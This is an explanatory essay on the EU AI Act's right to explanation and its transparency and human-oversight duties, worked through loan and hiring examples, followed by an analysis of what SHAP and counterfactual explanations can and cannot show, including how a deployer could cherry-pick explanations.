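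Sceptics regard the right as narrow. The Commission's original proposal did not include it, and Parliament added it later. According to Hospes and colleagues, Kelder and others argue that the Commission considered the Act's rules on transparency and human oversight sufficient, but those rules don't oblige a bank to explain anything to an applicant. The sceptics have a better point about scope, because the right covers only part of Annex III and doesn't apply where other EU law already requires an explanation. Nizioł finds the right very broad because of the conditions in the first paragraph of Article 86, but paragraph 3 removes much of that breadth in lending. The right seems more valuable where a person makes the decision with an AI system's help and no other EU law requires an explanation, as may often be the case in hiring.

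Official guidance may settle some of this. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, announced in January 2026 that the EDPB and the Commission were writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In June, *A view from Brussels* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

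### In force, but hardly usable yet

Article 86 kept its starting date of 2 August 2026 when the legislators postponed the high-risk rules. The amended Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, lists the exceptions to that general date, and they do not include Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

Even so, Farid probably can't use this right before December 2027, when Annex III systems first count as high-risk. He could counter that the list Article 86 refers to is already published, and that a bank can explain a refusal without waiting for technical standards.

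The grace period for systems already on the market is a greater obstacle. Article 111(2), as adopted by the European Parliament and Council in 2026, exempts operators of these systems, including deployers such as the bank, from the whole regulation except the prohibited practices in Article 5. The exemption therefore extends to Article 86, and it covers any program the bank uses today. If the software company doesn't change the design, the bank could still rely on the exemption years after December 2027.

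People also need to know that they can ask. Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used on them. According to Recital 93, the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. The article itself mentions only the use of the system, but Hospes and colleagues recommend reading it broadly. The manual advises companies to give the notice when they collect the data and to mention the right again in the decision letter. The duty to notify is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so it applies only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act doesn't require the bank to tell Farid that a program scored him.

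The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center notes that a company that fails to give this notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while the Act sets no specific fine for ignoring a request under Article 86. The 2026 amendment requires member states to set penalties, which may include fines, for any infringement by an operator. The penalty for a bank that refuses to explain a decision will therefore depend on national law. The Act also sets no deadline for answering a request, and the manual suggests using the GDPR's one-month limit.

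### Could the bank answer at all?

The bank can write most of Farid's letter on its own. It set the 10% limit, it has Greta's notes and the record of approvals, and it knows which data it entered into the program. It needs the software company mainly for help explaining why the estimate was high and what would have lowered it.

If the program shows the factors behind each estimate, Greta can pass them on, provided they are accurate. If it shows only "14%", the bank can re-enter Farid's application several times, changing one item each time, to find which single changes bring his estimate below 10%. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the program must accept trial entries and the contract must allow them. The method would also miss cases where only two changes together make a difference. A bank that buys finished scores from an agency can't run these tests.

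According to the manual, nobody can fully explain all the parameters of a complex model, and the explanation should be judged by what Farid needs. That makes the bank's task easier, but the bank still needs to know what affected the score. Parliament's draft linked the explanation to Article 13, which governs what providers must tell deployers. The final text drops the link, though Hospes and colleagues stress that a deployer can't explain a system whose output it can't interpret. Article 86 gives Farid no claim against the software company. Until Article 13 applies, the bank can require the company to explain what affected the score only if their contract provides for it.

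## A hiring tool: what providers must build and tell under Articles 13 and 14

Farid's bank could explain his refusal only as far as it understood the program it had bought. For high-risk systems, Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act will make the provider, the company that built the system, responsible for part of that understanding. Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer, and Article 14 covers what the deployer's staff must be able to do while the system runs.

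Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applications. The program reads each CV and application form, scores the applicant from 0 to 100 and lists everyone by score. When the chain advertises for a store manager, 200 people apply. The program recommends inviting 20 of them and rejecting the other 180. Ida, a recruiter, reviews the list and decides whom to interview. One applicant, Jamal, who ran a grocery shop in Syria for eleven years, ranks 143rd, with a score of 31.

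### A human decision doesn't lower the risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the software company can't avoid high-risk status by arguing that its program only makes suggestions and Ida decides. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, and a recruiter's involvement doesn't change that purpose. Human oversight is also one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so a provider can't use it to escape that status. The Commission's first example of a high-risk recruitment system closely resembles Ida's program. In that example, the system scores and ranks applicants, and recruiters may override the ranking, but it remains a primary input for their decision.

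The exemption in Article 6(3) doesn't apply either. A program that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify, according to the European Commission, but this one evaluates applicants by scoring them. Scoring Jamal's suitability is also profiling, which rules out the exemption altogether, as it did for Farid's bank.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, worry about the part of the exemption that covers programs which compare a finished human decision with earlier ones. Such a program must not be meant to replace or influence the decision without proper human review. But a recruiter may defer to it anyway, and the provider judges for itself whether the program qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption. In its later draft, the Commission expects the review to be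 "meaningful and comprehensive" and doesn't let the program propose a new assessment of the case. This partly addresses the concern, but providers would still assess themselves.

### What the instructions tell the chain

Article 13(1), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. How much transparency is required depends on the duties of providers and deployers in the same chapter, which include human oversight. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is unclear whether the software company must also give the chain what it would need to answer a request from Jamal for an explanation.

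The instructions for use must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and deployers must be able to understand them. Conciseness and completeness pull in different directions, and the Act doesn't say which should give way. For Ida's program, the central passage might read like this:

> The score estimates how likely an experienced recruiter would be to invite this applicant, not how well the applicant would do the job. Differences of less than 5 points are not meaningful. In tests on past applications, recruiters agreed with 91% of the program's recommendations to reject, but only 72% for applicants with qualifications from outside the EU. The program tends to score people too low if they send a scanned CV. Do not use it for jobs outside our shops and warehouses, and do not reject anyone on the score alone. For each applicant, the screen lists the three facts that affected the score most.

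This passage covers the five items in Article 13(3)(b) that matter most for understanding. The agreement rate and the warning about scans fall under item (ii), which requires the provider to state the expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Item (iii) requires the provider to describe circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse such as rejecting people on the score alone. The system's ability to list three facts helps explain its output, which is covered by item (iv). The 72% describes performance for a particular group, under item (v), and the explanation of what the score means helps the chain interpret it, under item (vii).

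The figure of 91% means that recruiters would have disagreed with about 16 of the program's 180 recommendations to reject. That is nearly as many people as the program recommends inviting. Ida doesn't know which 16 they are, so on this figure alone she is no better off than David was with his X-rays.

The group figure helps her more. Suppose 25 of the 180 rejected applicants have qualifications from outside the EU. If the program performs as it did in the tests, about 7 of those 25 rejections are mistakes, compared with about 9 of the other 155. If Ida has time to reread only 25 applications and picks them at random, she can expect to find 2 mistakes. If she rereads those 25 instead, she can expect to find 7, and she will read Jamal's application. So a single line in the instructions can help her judge when to rely on the program, even if it doesn't explain how the program works. However,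 the Act requires this line only "when appropriate".

The Act also lets the provider choose how to measure accuracy. In this example the measure is agreement with earlier recruiters, so if those recruiters undervalued foreign experience, a program that copied them perfectly would score 100%. The provider could instead track how the people the chain hired performed, but it wouldn't learn how the applicants the chain turned away would have done.

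### Does the Act require explainable models?

Items (iv) and (vii) apply only "where applicable". The natural reading of item (iv) is that a provider must describe how its program can explain its scores only if the program is able to. The item doesn't require anyone to build that capability.

Article 13(1) has no such qualification. A program that printed unlabelled numbers would breach it, however accurate the numbers were. But Ida doesn't need to be able to explain a score to interpret it. She can interpret a score of 31 if she knows what it estimates and how often such estimates are wrong, even if the program is a neural network whose workings nobody can describe.

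The words "use it appropriately" may require more. To know what to do with Jamal's 31 points, Ida would need to know whether the program counted his eleven years in the shop. If it skipped them because it didn't recognise the employer, she should ignore the score. The error rate for his group gives her reason to doubt his score, but she can confirm the doubt only with some account of how the program reached it. A lawyer could argue from this that Article 13(1) requires explanations of individual outputs in recruitment. The software company could answer that Ida can read Jamal's application herself, and that instructions to read every application from his group would achieve the same result.

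The company has the stronger argument. The Act requires an output that people can use properly, and lets the provider decide how to achieve this. However, Article 13(3)(d), which is not qualified by "where applicable", requires the instructions to describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. That seems to imply that every high-risk system has such measures, even if they are only a labelled scale and a warning.

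The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The document describes good practice and expressly offers no legal interpretation. Where reviewers have no natural baseline for judging a decision, for example when evaluating job performance, the EDPS sees clear advantages in models that people can follow directly, such as decision trees. For more complex models, it suggests separate explanation methods but warns that they have limits and sometimes increase overreliance.

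### The recruiter's screen

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For Jamal, the most relevant risk is discrimination. Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and each affects what Ida should see on her screen.

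Under point (a), she must be able to understand the program's capacities and limitations, monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. A limitation described on page 30 of the instructions won't help her while she works, so the screen should show it next to the applications it concerns. Next to Jamal's name, the screen might state that the program often scores qualifications from outside the EU too low. Other faults can't be seen in a single application. If the chain changes its application form and the program stops reading the field for work experience, each low score may look plausible, but a chart would show that average scores have dropped by 20 points since Monday.

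Point (b) concerns automation bias. The simplest feature would be a banner reminding Ida that the program can be wrong, but she would probably soon stop noticing it. A more demanding design would hide the score until she has recorded her own view, as the EDPS suggests where time allows. At three minutes per application, doing this for all 200 would take her ten hours, and the chain would lose most of the time it bought the program to save. Doing it for 20 chosen at random would take one hour. The screen could then show her how often she changed her mind after seeing the score, and in which direction.

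The program could also occasionally show Ida a fictional application with a deliberately wrong score and tell her afterwards whether she caught the error. The EDPS describes a similar technique from X-ray security screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats to keep staff alert.

Under point (c), Ida must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Again, the word "available" doesn't oblige the provider to develop such tools. A score of 31.4 suggests a precision that the program doesn't have. It would be better to show a range, explain what the score estimates and list the facts that affected it most, provided the list is accurate.

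Under point (d), she must be able to disregard or reverse the output, or not use the program at all. If she can reject Jamal with one click but needs a written justification to invite him, the screen makes it easier to follow the program's recommendation than to override it. Both choices should take the same effort. She should also be able to open the applications in alphabetical order without scores.

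Point (e) requires a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. If the hiring tool sends rejection letters automatically every evening, a safe state is one in which no more letters go out, so the button would have to stop the letters already in the queue as well as the ranking.

### What the chain has to arrange

Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure, and the software company, as provider, may use either or both. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as hiding the score at first. It can also identify measures for the chain, as deployer, to carry out, such as a rule that no recruiter should review more than 20 applications an hour. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use.

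This choice could tempt a provider to sell a bare list of scores with a page of advice. Article 14(1) limits that by requiring the system to be designed, with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. A provider can still pass much of the expense of oversight to its customers, and competition may encourage it to.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. For Ida, competence means knowing what a store manager does. Training should include examples of the program's mistakes, which the EDPS also recommends. Authority means she can invite the candidate ranked 143rd without asking her manager. Support surely includes enough time, although the Act doesn't specify how much.

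The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out a banned fan at a stadium gate. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These include some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

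An authority could check from records whether two people confirmed a match. This two-person requirement doesn't apply to Ida, though the chain could have a second recruiter review some of her rejections. The EDPS distinguishes between a reviewer who sees the first person's decision and two people who judge independently at the same time. Independent judgement protects better against a shared error, and the word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests the legislators had something like it in mind. But if both recruiters have already seen the 31 points, they aren't fully independent.

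### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Good features and a trained recruiter may still not produce good oversight. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers too optimistic, and each could prove wrong in Ida's office.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail with the hiring program |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its makers expected | Applicants start sending video CVs, and the program treats them as blank |
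| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It gives a former army cook 28 points instead of reporting that it knows no similar cases |
| Its output doesn't influence human judgement | Ida reads Jamal's application looking for reasons why he ranks so low |
| If a person supervises, the decision isn't automated | She confirms the top 20 every time |
| She has the authority to decide | Her manager questions every override but never an acceptance |
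| People and machines do better together | She overrules mostly good recommendations, as David did |
| She has the means to override | Moving an applicant up the list takes nine clicks |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A plausible reason for a low score stops her from looking further |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | The chain buys a weaker program because Ida will catch the errors |
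| She knows what to do | Nobody has told her when to depart from the ranking |
| She is able to do it | She reaches the 150th application at the end of a long day |
| She has the right intentions | Her bonus depends on filling posts quickly |

The scenarios on the right are invented, but the EDPS supports its list with real cases. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers also discouraged or even prohibited overrides, a problem that a better interface would not have solved.

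In Australia, the Robodebt system sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019 after comparing their reported income with tax data. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but many passed them without a proper check because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS names four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs the means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system and intentions that fit the role. The first three have counterparts in Articles 14 and 26(2), but neither article mentions intentions. A recruiter can be competent, well trained and fully authorised, and still approve every rejection so that she can finish work earlier. The chain could influence her intentions through her targets and bonus, which the Act doesn't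 regulate directly.

Despite its criticism of the eighth assumption in the table, the EDPS recommends explanations in the same publication. It is concerned that they describe a system's routine behaviour better than its failures in unusual cases, where Ida is needed most. Experiments on overseers give some support to this concern, but their results are mixed.

### Is awareness enough?

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions one. They found little in the drafting history to explain the choice. The European Parliament had warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals no longer contain that warning.

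Their main criticism is that Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to reduce it. A provider could read this as a duty to notify and think that a paragraph about the bias in the instructions is enough. Raising awareness and reducing the bias also call for different measures. A lighter workload may make Ida less likely to follow the program blindly without making her more aware of the tendency, while a lecture may make her more aware of it without making her less likely to do it.

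Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the duty doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Psychologists have linked the bias to the interface and the information it presents, but also to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The software company controls the interface and the instructions, while the chain controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 addresses only the provider, an approach inherited from product safety law, and Article 26(2) doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the two articles together, so that the "necessary" training and support include measures against automation bias wherever the deployer controls its causes. That reading is plausible, but a chain facing a fine would argue that it had no such explicit duty.

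The duty also doesn't cover the opposite error, Boris's habit of rejecting a program's good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A provider worried about Article 14(4)(b) might fill the screen with so many doubts that Ida overrules the program far too often. She would then invite weaker applicants and turn away people the program had rightly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier think the one-sided wording may reflect a decision to tolerate human mistakes as long as power doesn't shift to machines. If so, the decision is politically defensible, but the duty still doesn't require calibrated trust.

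They reject the narrow reading because Article 14(1) uses the word "effectively". If overseers must be able to oversee a system effectively, they argue, it isn't enough to distribute a warning without checking whether it worked. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to take measures that demonstrably reduce the bias.

The wording supports them only in part. Article 14(4) presents its five points as the way to implement the earlier paragraphs, so a provider can argue that the list defines effective oversight and that enabling awareness is enough. Article 14(1) also requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, not that they always do. If the chain makes Ida review 100 applications an hour, her failure doesn't prove that the screen was badly designed.

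But the words "can" and "effectively" together still impose some requirement. If a provider gave the screen to thirty competent recruiters with enough time and hardly any of them noticed obvious errors, it would be hard to argue that people can effectively oversee the program. Read this way, Article 14(1) sets a standard for the design, which a provider could test in a trial before selling the program. Meeting that standard would take more than a banner, though it wouldn't guarantee that recruiters in any particular office rely on the program appropriately.

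### Proving a breach

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider that breaches Article 14(4)(b) risks a substantial fine. An authority would first have to prove the breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and courts regularly establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, but one bad decision is weak evidence of automation bias. Ida may have rejected Jamal because she trusted the score too much, or because she read his application carefully and misjudged it. To find out which, an authority would need to examine many decisions or run an experiment that recreates her working conditions, and either would be slow and expensive.

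Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect authorities and courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions of work. An expert could look at what information the instructions contained about the bias, how the scores appeared on the screen and how long Ida spent on each application. If the log shows that she rejected 180 people in six minutes, no experiment is needed to establish that she barely reviewed them. The rate at which people agree with a system is harder to interpret. The EDPS reports that an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have accepted the recommendations blindly, or the system may usually have been right.

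Even with all of Ida's decisions on record, people may disagree about which ones were right. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring program whose provider considers the results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's 40%, so the program fails the provider's test. But interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably decide that the selection was fair.

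The provider's threshold doesn't bind the overseer. To protect applicants' fundamental rights, she would have to apply EU non-discrimination law, which has so far relied more on context than on fixed statistical limits. The provider, the overseer and a court could therefore each have a different idea of the correct result.

Even if the provider and the employer comply with Articles 14 and 26, data protection law may still treat the hiring decision as automated. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from SCHUFA that Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when the overseer is trained and aware of the bias. If Ida almost always follows the ranking, Jamal may be able to claim the same explanation as CK.

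### Guidance still to come

Companies that want to know what "appropriate and proportionate" means for a screen like Ida's have little official help. The draft guidelines from May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and they aren't binding. In them, the European Commission said it would issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers "in the future", but gave no date. In early December 2026, a year before Articles 13 and 14 start to apply to hiring programs, there was no sign of guidelines on either article.

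Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A standard on quality management came out in October 2026, but the others requested for high-risk systems were still in development.

Laux and Ruschemeier see the delay as an opportunity to make the standard on oversight refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that companies would have to keep up with the evidence on every relevant bias, not only automation bias. The standard might include a checklist of causes of bias and remedies that psychologists have verified. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require something so expensive for every high-risk system.

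## Whether SHAP and counterfactual explanations can do what the law asks

Farid's bank told him what would have lowered his estimated risk, and Ida's screen lists the three facts that affected each applicant's score most. Anyone can work these out by hand from a points table like Eva's. For a model with hundreds of inputs, a company needs a separate program, called an explanation algorithm, that examines the finished model and produces a short account of one output. Researchers call these accounts post-hoc explanations.

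Two common kinds of explanation for data in tables are counterfactual explanations, like the one in Farid's letter, and SHAP. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction into a contribution from each input, and could produce Ida's list. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that both kinds can be correct and still mislead their readers.

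### What an applicant reads into a counterfactual

To find a counterfactual, the algorithm searches for an imaginary applicant who resembles the real one but whom the model would accept. Somebody first has to decide how to measure resemblance, for example how many dollars of income count as much as a year of age. Trying every possible applicant would take too long, so most programs use shortcuts. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes one method in the widely used program DiCE. The method replaces one of the applicant's details with that of a random person in the training data, then two, then three, and stops at the first version the model accepts.

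In an example from Günther and colleagues, a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account applies for a loan. The bank refuses and advises her to increase her balance to $14,000. She expects a raise to $55,000, which would let her save $5,000 a year, so she plans to apply again at 34.

Her plan depends on things the bank hasn't told her. She assumes that a balance of $16,000 would be at least as good as $14,000 (monotonicity), and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more (stability of the counterfactual). She may also assume that the bank would give the same advice to people like her, such as applicants aged 30 to 35 who earn $45,000 to $55,000 and have saved less than $5,000. Without this stability around the input, a slightly different income on her form might have led to completely different advice.

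All three assumptions can hold in a simple model. The paper trained two models on the same US census data to predict whether people have a high income. One was a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions. Its boundary between high and low predictions had a few straight edges, and the counterfactual lay well inside the favourable area. The other was a random forest, which combines many trees, here 20. Its boundary was so ragged that small changes to the counterfactual made the prediction unfavourable again. Even working more hours than the counterfactual suggested could do this.

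If Karin's bank uses a model like that, she could return with $14,000 and be turned down because she is now 34. The letter would still have been true when the bank wrote it. A bank with a simple model could have sent her the same letter, so she can't tell from it whether her plan is sound.

### When an explanation carries information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this problem into a mathematical test. Suppose Karin knows only what type of model the bank uses. Let A be all the models of that type that would have given her the same result, and let B be the models in A for which the bank's explanation is also true. Then pick some other applicants at random. The explanation is informative if there is a chance that some model in A gives these people a combination of results that no model in B gives. If the models in B can produce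 every combination that the models in A can, Karin has learned nothing from the explanation about how the bank's model treats anyone else.

Counterfactuals from an ordinary search fail this test if the model can be a tree of any depth or any continuous function. A model this flexible could accept the imaginary Karin with $14,000 whatever results it gave the other applicants.

A 2026 paper shows that monotonicity alone doesn't make the explanation informative, because it covers only people who match the imaginary Karin in everything except one feature, and a random applicant almost never does. Either kind of stability does make it informative, because it determines the model's decision for a whole range of applicants. A guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists would also work, since the model would then have to refuse everyone closer to Karin than the imaginary Karin is, but search programs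 usually can't give that guarantee.

These results apply even if the bank is honest and calculates everything perfectly, and even if Karin pools her letter with those of a hundred other applicants.

The test is demanding, though, because it counts only what Karin can rule out with certainty. If she has good reason to think that banks rarely use erratic models, she may still learn something from the letter. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the test to future research. They also reject the conclusion that post-hoc explanations are useless. An occasional wrong conclusion is tolerable for a developer looking for bugs, but often not for a person who relies on an explanation in a high-risk setting.

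How much this matters legally depends on what the person wants to do. Eva wanted to correct a mistake in her file, so she only needed to know what the result would have been without the unpaid bill. An explanation needs little more than that to fit the CJEU's remark about telling people how different data would have changed the result. Karin wants to know what will happen in two years, and she can't learn that from a single counterfactual.

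### How SHAP divides up a prediction

For a model with n inputs, SHAP splits the prediction for a person x like this:

f(x) = Φ₁(x) + Φ₂(x) + … + Φₙ(x) + E(f(X))

Here f(x) is the model's output for that person, each Φ is the contribution of one input, and E(f(X)) is the average output for a comparison group. To calculate the contributions, the algorithm starts from the average and fills in the person's details one at a time, recording how much each one changes the average output. These changes depend on the order in which the details are filled in, so the algorithm averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

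Suppose a model scores the risk of heart disease from 0 to 100 based only on whether the patient is over 50 and whether exercise gives her chest pain (angina). Without angina, younger patients get 12 points and older ones 60. With angina, younger patients get 48 and older ones 40. If the four groups are equally common, the average score is 40.

For a younger patient with angina, filling in her age first lowers the average from 40 to 30, halfway between 12 and 48. If her angina comes first, the average rises from 40 to 44, and her age then raises it to 48. Age therefore changes the average by –10 in one order and +4 in the other, and its contribution is the mean of the two, –3. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

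| Patient with angina | Average | Contribution of age | Contribution of angina | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40 | –3 | +11 | 48 |
| Older | 40 | +3 | –3 | 40 |

Among patients with angina, the model gives older ones 8 points fewer. A doctor who looks only at age might conclude that the model rates them at greater risk, because the contribution of age rises from –3 to +3. She won't see that the contribution of angina falls by 14 at the same time.

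The numbers above are invented, but Günther and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained on real patient records. Across the whole dataset, age contributed –0.22 on the model's own scale for one 43-year-old and about zero at 53, which suggests that predicted risk rises with age. For one patient, a plot of the 50 most similar patients also showed the contribution of age rising. But when they changed only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased, because the contributions of other features, possibly including angina, had changed too.

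The plot would have been reliable if the model were additive, meaning that its output is a sum of parts that each depend on a single input. Eva's score was additive, because an unpaid bill lowered it by 14 points regardless of her age. In an additive model, the SHAP value of an input equals that input's part minus that part's average. The invented heart model isn't additive because the effect of age depends on angina, and most complex models contain many such interactions.

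Even in an additive model, the curve for age could jump up at 43 and down at 44, so a single SHAP value would be a poor guide to slightly older patients. Theorems from 2025 show that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models built from such trees. It becomes informative if the depth of the trees is limited. In practice, in a random forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth, age contributed positively for some patients and negatively for others of almost the same age.

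Likewise, if Ida's list includes Jamal's eleven years in his shop among the facts that lowered his score, she can't conclude that ten years would have given him a higher score.

### What an explanation card adds

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating which conclusions the explanation supports. Their card for a refused loan applicant uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, with amounts in deutschmarks (DM).

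| Part of the card | What the bank states | What the applicant can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and advice | It refused her because she has no savings. She should open a savings account and put in 100 DM. | What she has to change |
| Where the advice holds | It holds for any savings above 100 DM, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference. | She can save more or move house, but a checking account could cost her the loan |
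| Where it may fail | Changes in other features, such as her job or number of dependants, could alter the result. | She shouldn't count on the loan if these change |
| Similar applicants | Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and advice. | The advice follows a pattern and isn't a quirk of her data |

Few applicants would have guessed that they should avoid opening a checking account.

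The SHAP card is for a doctor and is more technical. It begins with the classification "sick" and the score of 0.565, with a note that positive scores mean sick. It then lists the range of patients it covers, such as men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160. This range comes from the 50 patients most similar to the one in question.

Each feature has its own plot below that. In the plot for age, a red dot marks the patient's SHAP value, blue dots mark those of similar patients, and a blue line shows the trend. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the authors varied only each patient's age. The doctor can read the trend as the approximate effect of age if the dotted lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

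This works because a model can be roughly additive for similar patients even if it isn't for all patients. The paper proves that if the other features account for a variance of at most ε in each of n SHAP values, an additive model can match the real one in that range with a mean squared error of at most n²ε.

With a card, the bank has to work out and write down what Karin can conclude from a counterfactual, which she would otherwise have to know for herself. An authority could then check the bank's statement by inventing a few hundred applicants who fit the conditions on the card and running them through the model. A single refusal would prove the statement wrong. But the card would not stop the bank from replacing the model before Karin returns.

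Some cards will show only that an explanation is nearly worthless, because the advice holds for a tiny range or the dotted lines are far apart. The authors consider this a strength, since the reader at least finds out. A greater weakness is that the loan card was based on a single decision tree, so they could read its conditions directly off the branches. They used random forests mainly to illustrate the problem with counterfactuals, and haven't yet shown that a bank could produce a useful loan card for such a complex model.

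They say only that cards "could help" providers meet Article 13, because a card helps deployers interpret an output and shows them the limits of the explanation. They don't claim that having cards is enough to comply, and they expect companies to rely mainly on harmonised standards. For Article 86, they suggest that the deployer could draw on the card for its own explanation. A card for Farid would cover what affected the program's estimate, but Greta would still have to explain her own reasons.

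The paper does not test the cards on users and leaves this to future work. It cites VanNostrand and colleagues (2024), who found that counterfactuals with ranges are easier to understand, which is encouraging for the loan card. It is unknown whether doctors can read the dotted lines or whether the cards improve anyone's decisions.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

A company that has to choose between explanation methods might prefer a ranking. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, offer one for ten methods that work with any type of model. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups:

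- Faithfulness covers whether an explanation names only features that affected the output, leaves none of them out, and covers the model's full rationale.
- Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether the explanations resist manipulation.
- Complexity covers how short and how detailed an explanation is.

One of the authors, a legal expert, then determined which properties each article of the Act requires. A mandatory property gets a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The final score is the average of the groups that the article requires. The authors exclude methods that don't fit the article's purpose, such as those that describe only the whole model when Article 86 requires an explanation of one decision.

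For Article 86, SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, an average of 0.80. It ranks first, ahead of Anchors (0.68), which produces short if-then rules. DiCE, the counterfactual program, scores 0.67 by the same formula. SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84.

The authors say that the scores don't prove compliance and are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods. They had ChatGPT draft the 1-to-5 ratings, then changed every one after checking the literature. They found that varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 left the rankings unchanged, but they didn't vary the ratings.

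The ratings strongly affect the scores. SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for stability, which the authors define as similar cases getting similar explanations. But they justify this rating by saying that SHAP is usually stable "for a fixed model and input", which is a different property. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP values are only as stable as the model they explain. With the lowest rating for stability, SHAP's score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors. SHAP probably doesn't deserve the lowest rating for every model, but a single rating can't reflect how its stability varies between models.

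### When the bank chooses the explanation

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between people who share a goal and people whose interests conflict. A company that develops a skin cancer program with doctors wants the doctors to understand it. A bank that has refused an applicant knows she may use its explanation against it, so the bank has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

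The bank can choose from many counterfactuals. In a German credit dataset with 20 facts per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person. With SHAP, the bank can choose the comparison group. If it compares a woman only with other women, her sex gets a contribution of exactly zero, even if the model lowers every woman's score. In a small example by Bordt and colleagues, changing the comparison group shifted almost the entire contribution from one feature to another.

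Hinns and colleagues give an example of how a bank could exploit this. The bank tells Alice that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. The bank claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest facts, so by its own rule it should have given her the explanation about her sex. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's actual rule would have ranked another one higher.

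An auditor will find this hard to prove, because a bank can look at all the candidates before announcing a rule that favours the one it likes. In the paper's test, a provider claimed to change as few facts as possible but secretly avoided changing sex, relationship and marital status. An audit of ten people found nothing wrong, but an audit of 100 found 8 whose explanations broke the stated rule.

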